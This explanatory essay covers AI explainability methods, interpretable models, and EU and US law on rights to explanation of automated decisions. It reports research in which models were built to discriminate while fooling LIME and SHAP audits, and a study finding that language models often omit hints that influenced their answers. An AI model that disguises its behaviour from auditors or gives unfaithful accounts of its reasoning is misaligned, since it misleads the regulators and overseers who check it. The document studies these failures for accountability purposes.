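For camera images, a common method produces a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the network's score for, say, "pedestrian", and colours the pixels with the largest effect.

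People tend to judge a heat map by whether it highlights something sensible, which is a poor test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that explains the network should change completely. Simple pixel-by-pixel maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

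In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95 percent of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Some of its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

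*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of such tests depend on the task. It used images with two objects and networks trained to identify only one of them, so the right area to highlight was known in advance. Guided BackProp passed by highlighting the right object. Outside such artificial tasks, nobody has a correct map to compare with, so a heat map of a car's camera image is hard to verify.

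Even an accurate map of the areas a network relied on does not show how the network used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for why it might be a Siberian husky and one for why it might be a flute. If a map highlighted the shadow under the motorway bridge, the driver would learn where the network had found something, but not whether it had taken the shadow for a lorry or a hole in the road.

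### When an explanation hides the real reason

These failures can happen to an honest operator, but a dishonest one can also make explanations misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with data on American criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. The researchers built models that decided real cases solely by race or gender but did not discriminate on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP use to test a model.

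| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The percentages show how often the explanation ranked an irrelevant feature first instead of race or gender. Hiding bias from SHAP was somewhat harder, and the models built to do so made the same decisions as the undisguised ones in only 75 to 91 percent of cases. Still, a regulator shouldn't clear a model of discrimination based on either method. Records of the operator's real decisions would be better evidence, because the disguise worked only on artificial cases.

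An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a model uses a particular input. American courts use a risk score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to reproduce the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Her objection concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores, not whether their effects are fair.

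Language models can state their reasons in words. Researchers can test these reasons by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it has affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models this way. The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases where it influenced the answer, or 69.7 percent. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

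Those figures depend on the grading method. A language model graded the answers, and a second grading procedure raised the average to 82.6 percent and reversed the order of two related models: OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from 81.0 to 71.9 percent, while OLMo-3-7B-Think rose from 56.9 to 80.2. By either measure, models often left out something that had influenced them. Mentioning a hint is also a fairly weak test, since a model could mention it and still give a false account of everything else. The driving models that state reasons have a similarly mixed record.

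These weaknesses matter less to engineers than to the public, because engineers can treat an explanation as provisional and test it further. Companies seem to use the methods this way. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanations internally to check their models for errors. Participants said privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good explanations in real time made it hard to offer explanations to users.

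### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than explanations of opaque ones. A stand-in model used to explain an opaque one must sometimes be wrong about it, because if the two always matched, the opaque model would be unnecessary. If the stand-in agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation is the explanation.

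She compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model of three rules that a program found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

COMPAS and the three-rule model were about equally accurate on the Broward County data. The three-rule model also needs fewer entries, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73). A judge can see that the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current crime and can allow for that. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

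COMPAS isn't a product of machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. It is opaque because it is secret, and she thinks the reason for the secrecy is commercial, since nobody could charge much for a model with only three rules. She answers the objection that people will game a published model by arguing that a good model rewards real improvement, so that raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This argument works for debts, which people actually have to repay, but is less convincing for ranking signals that spammers can fake.

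### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be less interpretable. Her claim is strongest for data in rows and columns with meaningful headings, such as records of trips, loans or bookings. She accepts that neural networks have a large advantage on images, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into these networks too.

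Most of the evidence concerns additive models, which fit a separate curve to each input and add the results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found "no strict trade-off".

A purely additive model, however, could not reproduce the fraud score. If it correctly gave 0.2 to a booking with neither sign and 0.3 to a booking with either one, each sign would add 0.1. A booking with both would then score only 0.4, and the company would accept it. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a leading interpretable model, avoids this problem by including terms for pairs of inputs. An extra 0.5 for the combination brings the total to 0.9, and the tourist could see the true reason in the formula.

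A newer benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), shows a larger loss of performance than Kruschel and colleagues found. It uses 51 datasets selected from 1,053 and rates models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91 percent. The table uses the standings published in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), with win rates calculated from the Elo scores.

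| Model | Type | Elo | Expected win rate against the EBM | Average error reduction needed to match the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Interpretable | 988 | 18% | 34% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| LightGBM | Many combined decision trees | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |

LightGBM, the kind of opaque model that companies have used for years, usually beats the EBM by a small margin, but it loses on more than a quarter of datasets. Neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables have since beaten the EBM by a much wider margin. When Rudin wrote in 2018, an operator could often choose an interpretable model and lose very little performance. This is harder to argue in late 2026, at least for the small and medium-sized datasets in this benchmark.

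Rudin would object that such contests use fixed datasets. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by much more than that. TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, such as fraud records, which change as criminals adapt. An operator's engineers may notice such a change sooner if they can read the model.

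Interpretable models have other problems. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says that the pair terms in EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. His simpler version came close to their accuracy on six datasets. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another, and that those using very few inputs can be unfair to rare groups. A readable formula describes the model faithfully, but another formula might have fitted the data just as well and treated the tourist differently.

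It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model will perform best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, such as travel time, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and genuine. The methods that most strongly prioritised small models took much longer to train.

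Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker proposal fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much between datasets that it can only be measured on the operator's own data. The public could then judge whether the extra accuracy justified the opacity. It might for a fraud score that mistakenly blocks a few bookings, but a gain of 1 percent probably would not justify using an opaque model for bail decisions.

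### Looking inside the network

Other researchers try to interpret the numbers inside the network. This is hard because a number in a middle layer, such as the one multiplied by 0.37 in the earlier example, usually mixes several things. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert these numbers into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then look for what each feature responds to, and can switch it off to see whether the output changes.

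Sparse autoencoders can already help produce usable interpretable models for small networks that work on tables. *XNNTab* (2025) uses them to build an interpretable network that did about as well as an ordinary neural network on seven datasets. It scored below XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, on six of the seven, usually by a small margin. At the largest gap, it scored 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942 on a scale from 0 to 1.

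Networks that drive cars or write search answers are far larger. For these networks, the technique can give engineers leads, such as a feature that becomes active whenever a shadow under a bridge appears in the camera image, but it can't yet provide a complete and tested account of why the car braked. People still have to interpret each feature, and they can get it wrong. The technique also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which motorists, publishers and ride-hailing drivers don't have.

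## What the law requires companies to explain

Explanation methods help a driver or a publisher only if the operator has to use them and share the results. To hold an operator to account for an automated decision, a person must know that software made it, understand it well enough to dispute it, and get an answer from someone with the power to change it. Even an exact explanation of why software closed a driver's account will not get her back to work if she can reply only to an automated mailbox.

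### What the GDPR guarantees

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

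Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their data, which is how the Oxford researchers obtained Uber drivers' trip records. If a company makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects (Article 22), it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same information even without a request.

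Many decisions fall outside these rules, which apply only when the software uses personal data, no human plays a real part in the decision, and the effect on the person is significant. A driver who loses her account may meet the last condition because she loses her income, but a tourist whose booking is blocked by a fraud score has probably lost too little to qualify.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, argued in draft guidance in 2025 that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

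People can use these rights only if they know about them. In a survey for the AP, nearly two in five Dutch respondents did not know they could ask for human intervention, PPC Land reported in *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026).

### The refused phone contract

The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which is not binding in itself, so lawyers disputed whether the right existed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

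An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good, and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although the company had told CK nothing more. She went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the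 six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result in their own case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so the person can understand which of their data it used.

The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and doing so would not be enough. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A company also cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. If its engineers cannot explain a model, they may need to replace it with an interpretable one.

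The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation. The Court also requires that people understand which of their data a company used, so a lender should not be able to mention only an applicant's income if her postcode also affected the decision.

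The words "actually applied" also in effect require faithful explanations. Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result that the phone operator relied on, and why that result differed from the one it gave CK. The Court did not discuss how closely an after-the-fact explanation must match an opaque model. This is the main open question for a method such as LIME, whose formula can be wrong even about the case it explains.

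**Trade secrets.** Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law generally denied access to data whenever access would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

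CK may therefore never see the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted, but a judge could use it to check the company's account. This compromise is sensible but slow. The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found in CK's favour.

The AP has since set out its expectations in more detail in draft guidance of April 2026, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarised in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The draft separates general explanations from case explanations. Companies should give everyone the general explanation, usually before the decision, and provide a case explanation on request. The case explanation should cover the data they used, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores and the link between the data and the outcome. The AP recommends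 a short overview with further detail a click away, and advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. According to its workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP planned to publish final guidance later in 2026.

### The deactivated Uber and Ola drivers

Ride-hailing drivers had been using the GDPR for years before CK's case reached the Court of Justice. Several went to the Dutch courts to sue Uber and Ola, an Indian company that then operated in Britain. Uber had closed some of their accounts over alleged fraud, and said its employees had reviewed the cases.

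On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers had been little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation. It also treated the allocation of trips, the calculation of prices and Ola's fraud scores as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. The court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to tell drivers nothing. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still had not given the deactivated drivers enough information.

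A separate complaint led to a fine of EUR 824,990,000. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The AP, the Dutch data protection authority, took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the AP found Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and had not told drivers enough about those decisions.

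Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority, CNIL, attributes the breach to the complete absence of human intervention. The AP did not have to show that any of these drivers had been honest or good at the job, because Uber may rate and remove drivers but may not leave a decision with such consequences entirely to software.

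The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4 percent. The AP has not published the number of drivers affected, so it is hard to judge whether the fine is proportionate to the harm.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. A spokesperson called the fine "disproportionate" and said Uber's policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That is compatible with the AP's account, since the regulator says Uber has stopped the violations. A court may reduce or annul the fine. By May 2026, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR, PPC Land reports.

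In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, the law behind the fine, from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. The new text would make clear that a company may leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it.

### New rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives drivers much stronger rights to an explanation than the GDPR. It covers self-employed drivers as well as employees. It applies both to decisions that software made alone and to those it only "supported", so a company could not avoid it by having a person approve every decision. Its definition of automated decisions expressly includes the pricing of individual jobs.

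Companies must give workers a general written explanation of the main factors in their automated decisions, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the outcome. This matters to the dispute over personalised pay because a company would have to state whether a driver's record of refusing trips affects her offers. Workers must receive the information by their first working day, whenever they ask, and before any change that affects their working conditions. A company replacing a fixed commission with dynamic pricing would therefore have to explain the new system before introducing it.

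Workers can also ask for a case explanation of any automated decision, and the company must name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. If the company suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.

The directive does not expressly require companies to tell drivers what the passenger paid, so a driver could learn exactly which factors determine her pay and still not know what share of the fare the company keeps.

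Most European drivers can't use these rights yet. A directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their country has written it into national law. Only four of the 27 member states did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

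*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that France, where the complaint against Uber began, was still drafting its law the day before the deadline. Countries that miss the deadline risk fines. Until they pass their laws, their drivers must rely mainly on the GDPR.

### High-risk AI and search rankings

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including some that allocate work according to people's behaviour or help decide whether to end their contracts. If a person believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice.

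Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk, to as late as December 2027 for systems used at work, so drivers may not be able to rely on Article 86 in December 2026. It also applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so it would add little for drivers once their country has adopted the Platform Work Directive.

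An EU regulation that has applied since July 2020 requires search engines to explain in general terms how they rank results. They must publish the main factors that determine ranking and their relative importance. They don't have to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would be reasonably certain to let people manipulate results in ways that harm consumers. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

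The Digital Services Act, in force for the largest services since 2023, requires very large search engines to offer users at least one ranking option that is not based on profiling. Regulators such as the European Commission can also order these companies, including Google, to explain how their ranking systems work, but the owner of the baking site cannot.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22. Companies may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it, and the Platform Work Directive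 does not apply to drivers in Britain.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it does have rules for particular industries. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, however complex its model is. This duty dates from the 1970s, which suggests companies can give useful explanations of individual decisions on a large scale when the law requires it.

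Some states have passed laws that apply more directly to ride-hailing. A 2024 Colorado law requires companies to tell drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received for each trip. Companies don't have to explain the algorithm, but these figures show drivers the take rate, information that British drivers lost under dynamic pricing. New York's law on algorithmic pricing requires many businesses to display a notice if they set a price using the customer's personal data. The notice does not have to state which data they used or how much the data affected the price, and ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate distance and time are exempt.

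American law requires even less explanation from search companies. In cases since 2003, courts have treated search rankings as opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech, which makes it hard for site owners to challenge their rankings.

### A pay offer, a ranking and a braking decision

The table shows how far EU law helps the people in the earlier examples.

| Decision | General explanation | Case explanation |
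|---|---|---|
| Closing a driver's account | Yes | Yes, if software alone decided; more widely where the Platform Work Directive is in national law |
| A pay offer | Yes, where the directive is in national law | Yes, where the directive is in national law; elsewhere the driver must show a significant effect |
| A search ranking | The main factors only | Generally no |
| Sudden braking | General instructions and warnings | No |

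Suppose the driver who was offered €11.40 for a twenty-minute trip works in Estonia. She can ask why the offer was lower than last night's. A good answer might be that fewer passengers were waiting nearby and that her record of refusing trips did not affect the offer. She has only seconds to accept, so the answer would come too late for this trip, but it could help her decide when to work next week.

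In a country that has not adopted the directive, she would have to rely on the GDPR. The company could argue that one offer is too small to affect her significantly. The Amsterdam appeal ruling helps her, because a driver's whole income comes from such offers. The collective action filed in September 2026 may clarify the point.

The baking-site owner has a weaker case for an explanation. Google ranks her page mainly on its content, links and clicks, and the GDPR protects people's data, not their websites' rankings. She can read about the main ranking factors but has no general right to learn how they applied to her recipe. The Commission's July 2026 decision on Google's search results does not change this. If Google penalises her site manually, it will send her a notice with more detail than the law on ranking requires.

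The motorist whose car braked beneath the bridge has no right to a case explanation either. Article 22 does not fit his case well, because the software reacted to a shadow rather than to information about him. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets owners of connected products obtain data the products generate. This could include the car's speed and braking, but the law generally does not cover information a company derives from the raw data, so it may exclude how the software classified the shadow.

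A motorist has more leverage over the manufacturer if someone is hurt. New EU rules on product liability cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. The driver of a car behind could use these rules too. They would have made it riskier for Tesla to tell the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case that it did not have the crash data. But the rules apply only to claims for damage, so a motorist who was frightened but suffered no damage could not use them to get an explanation.

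### Companies' objections

Companies object that case explanations are expensive. A driver may receive dozens of offers in a day, and the Platform Work Directive lets her question any of them. Software could produce most of the answers, since the company already holds the inputs and can rerun its model with one of them changed. Staffing costs more, because a company must pay trained people to talk to drivers and have someone available to decide on suspensions even at night, when a passenger may report a dangerous driver. The expense seems justified for decisions that end someone's income, but it is harder to justify for every small difference in pay. A clear general explanation and a record of fares would answer many questions about pay more cheaply.

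Companies also fear that explanations will help people manipulate their systems, especially those that detect fraud. Under the AP's draft guidance, a company that withholds information for this reason must identify a specific risk, explain as much as it safely can, and tell the person that it has held something back and why. For example, it could tell a suspended driver that the recorded routes of 14 trips did not match the fares, without revealing how many mismatches trigger a suspension. This would let an honest driver produce evidence about those trips without giving a dishonest one much new information.

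The Court of Justice answered the objection about trade secrets most fully. Under its solution, companies do not have to publish their models, but regulators need the time and skill to examine them. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that rising complaints were stretching its members, according to PPC Land. Between 2018 and 2023, the Dutch data protection authority imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its cases.

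## The argument that reliable results make explanation unnecessary

Giving explanations costs companies money and can help people cheat, and explanations produced after the fact may be wrong. Several philosophers therefore argue that a system with good results doesn't need to be explained. They have developed the argument mostly for medicine. In its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. People want to know how a system decides mainly so that they can tell whether to rely on its results.
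2. Tests can show how often the results are right, even if nobody understands how the system produces them.
3. Explanations are a poorer guide. Those produced after the fact can be unfaithful, and an operator that has to use an interpretable model may get worse results.
4. People already rely on medicines and human experts without knowing how the medicines work or how the experts reach their conclusions.
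5. Therefore, when tests show that an opaque system does better than the alternatives, people can reasonably rely on it without an explanation, and a rule requiring one could do harm.

The argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 2. If people want an explanation for some other purpose, such as showing that a decision was unfair, good results won't satisfy them. If people can't agree on what a right result would be, no test can show how often a system produces one.

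*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found no consensus among experts on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time. One camp follows the philosopher Alex John London in putting accuracy first. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who wants explainability to be a basic principle of medical ethics, alongside older ones such as justice and respect for patients' autonomy.

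### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and had used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism was still uncertain. He argued that they had good reason to use these drugs because patients got better.

A convincing explanation can mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that removing as much tissue as possible would stop it from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

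London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk. If an interpretable model detects 92 percent of cancers and an opaque one detects 95 percent, using the interpretable model would leave 30 more people undiagnosed among every 1,000 with cancer. Unless some other benefit makes up for such losses, a general preference for simpler models is, in London's words, "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the phrase to dispute it.

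The 2025 review supports London with a mathematical point. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can equal the best model overall but never beat it:

accuracy of the best interpretable model ≤ accuracy of the best model of any kind

This is true of the best models that could exist, but an operator has to choose among models its engineers can build and repair. The actual loss of accuracy varies between datasets.

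London also sets the condition that regulators approve a system only for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why this matters. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so few of them had died. Using the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed people.

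The researchers preferred a less accurate, interpretable model in which they could correct the effect of asthma. London replies that the network had correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose. He is right, but somebody first had to notice that the purposes differed. Nobody could have learned this from the network's accuracy, but a doctor reading an interpretable model could have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

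The comparison with drugs is also weaker for systems that keep changing. Today's aspirin tablets contain the same drug that researchers tested, but Uber retrained its travel-time network every week. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system. A doctor who has learned when to distrust a model may have to relearn this after each update.

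### What it takes to call a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can trust a dose because the system usually gets doses right, even if none of them could retrace the calculation. The theory compares two probabilities:

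P(next result is right, from a reliable system) > P(next result is right, from an unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

Suppose two systems have each calculated ten doses correctly. Engineers have compared the first system's results with known solutions and patient data, and checked that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model. Nobody has run these checks on the second system. Staff have a much better reason to trust the first system's eleventh dose, even though both systems have the same record.

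Durán and Jongsma argue that if a second program explains an opaque model, people need a reason to believe the second program, which may be opaque too. This is a good objection to relying on LIME or a heat map alone, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which don't need a second program to explain them.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adds that high accuracy is not enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to distinguish convicted or wanted people from people without convictions. Given one random photo from each group, the network would rate the convicted or wanted person as more "criminal" about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real difference between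 the two sets of photos.

Durán still considers the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and he sees no basis for inferring it from the shape of a person's mouth. In his view, a reliable system must also fit established knowledge and withstand criticism from other experts. He thinks an explanation would not have helped, because a list of facial features can't justify calling anyone a criminal. But such a list would show that the network used only people's faces to classify them, which is the reason for rejecting it.

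This demanding definition makes the reliability argument more convincing but harder for the public to use. Passengers and drivers can't inspect an operator's tests or follow the experts' debates, so they have to take other people's word that a system is reliable.

A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients and had some success in the United States, although IBM's claims for it were reportedly exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore treats reliability as a "defeasible" reason to use a result, one that further evidence can overturn, and ties reliability to the setting in which the system works.

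*A moving target* points out that when people use reliability to decide between a person and a system that disagree, the answer can depend on how broadly they compare the two. Suppose a system diagnoses a disease correctly in 95 percent of all patients and a doctor in 90 percent, but among patients under 30 the system is right in only 80 percent of cases and the doctor still in 90. For a patient of 25, the figures for under-30s are the better guide, but nobody may have collected figures for the group that matters. Even without those figures, if the doctor could see that the system had relied on a sign that means little in young people, she would know to trust her own judgment.

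Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it. They give the example of a system that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Even if the result is correct, doctors who put safety first could disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

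### Other ways to get what explanations provide

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination. She argues that they should aim at that goal directly and consider every means of reaching it.

Her approach works well for detecting discrimination, because an auditor can look for it in records of a model's real decisions without any explanation of the model.

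Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*, she compares a causal account of a neural network to the reply of a person who, when asked "Why did you say that?", describes how their neurons fired. The reply could be entirely true and still give no reason to accept what the person said. She acknowledges that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the idea of interpretability.

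In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue more narrowly against after-the-fact explanations, which they say give people "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how a model works. A tiny change in an image can also produce a very different explanation. They would rather regulators require clinical trials that measure how well a device performs when its intended users operate it.

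A clinical trial would be better evidence than a heat map, but regulators often didn't ask for one. Babic and colleagues report that most medical AI devices had reached the American market by a route that required their makers to show similarity to an existing device, usually without a trial. A company that hasn't properly tested its system's reliability can't use it as a reason not to explain the system.

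Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the result changes, which is a way of answering the "what if" questions people ask about AI systems. In practice, then, they reject some kinds of explanation and recommend another.

Some philosophers are more tolerant of simplified explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that putting people's understanding ahead of a complete or faithful account of a network's calculations is broadly right. This is reasonable when the simplification leaves out detail, but much less so when it gives a false reason, as when a driver reads "fewer riders nearby" although the number of riders did not affect her pay.

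### The comparison with human decision-makers

In 2019 Zerilli and three colleagues asked whether people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Patients and courts accept such reasons anyway. Durán and Jongsma use this argument to defend doctors who work with opaque systems, and add that doctors already use MRI scanners without fully understanding them.

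The 2025 review rejects the comparison with scanners because the radiologists who interpret the images understand the physics. It suggests a better comparison is clinical guidelines, which doctors follow routinely although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The review also cites an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

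In one respect, machines are easier to hold to account than people. An engineer can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing one fact each time, while a human manager would remember the earlier cases and might guess the purpose of the test. But only someone with access to the model can run this test. A driver can't run it on Uber's pricing software, though she could question a human manager and point out that his answer contradicts what he told her last week.

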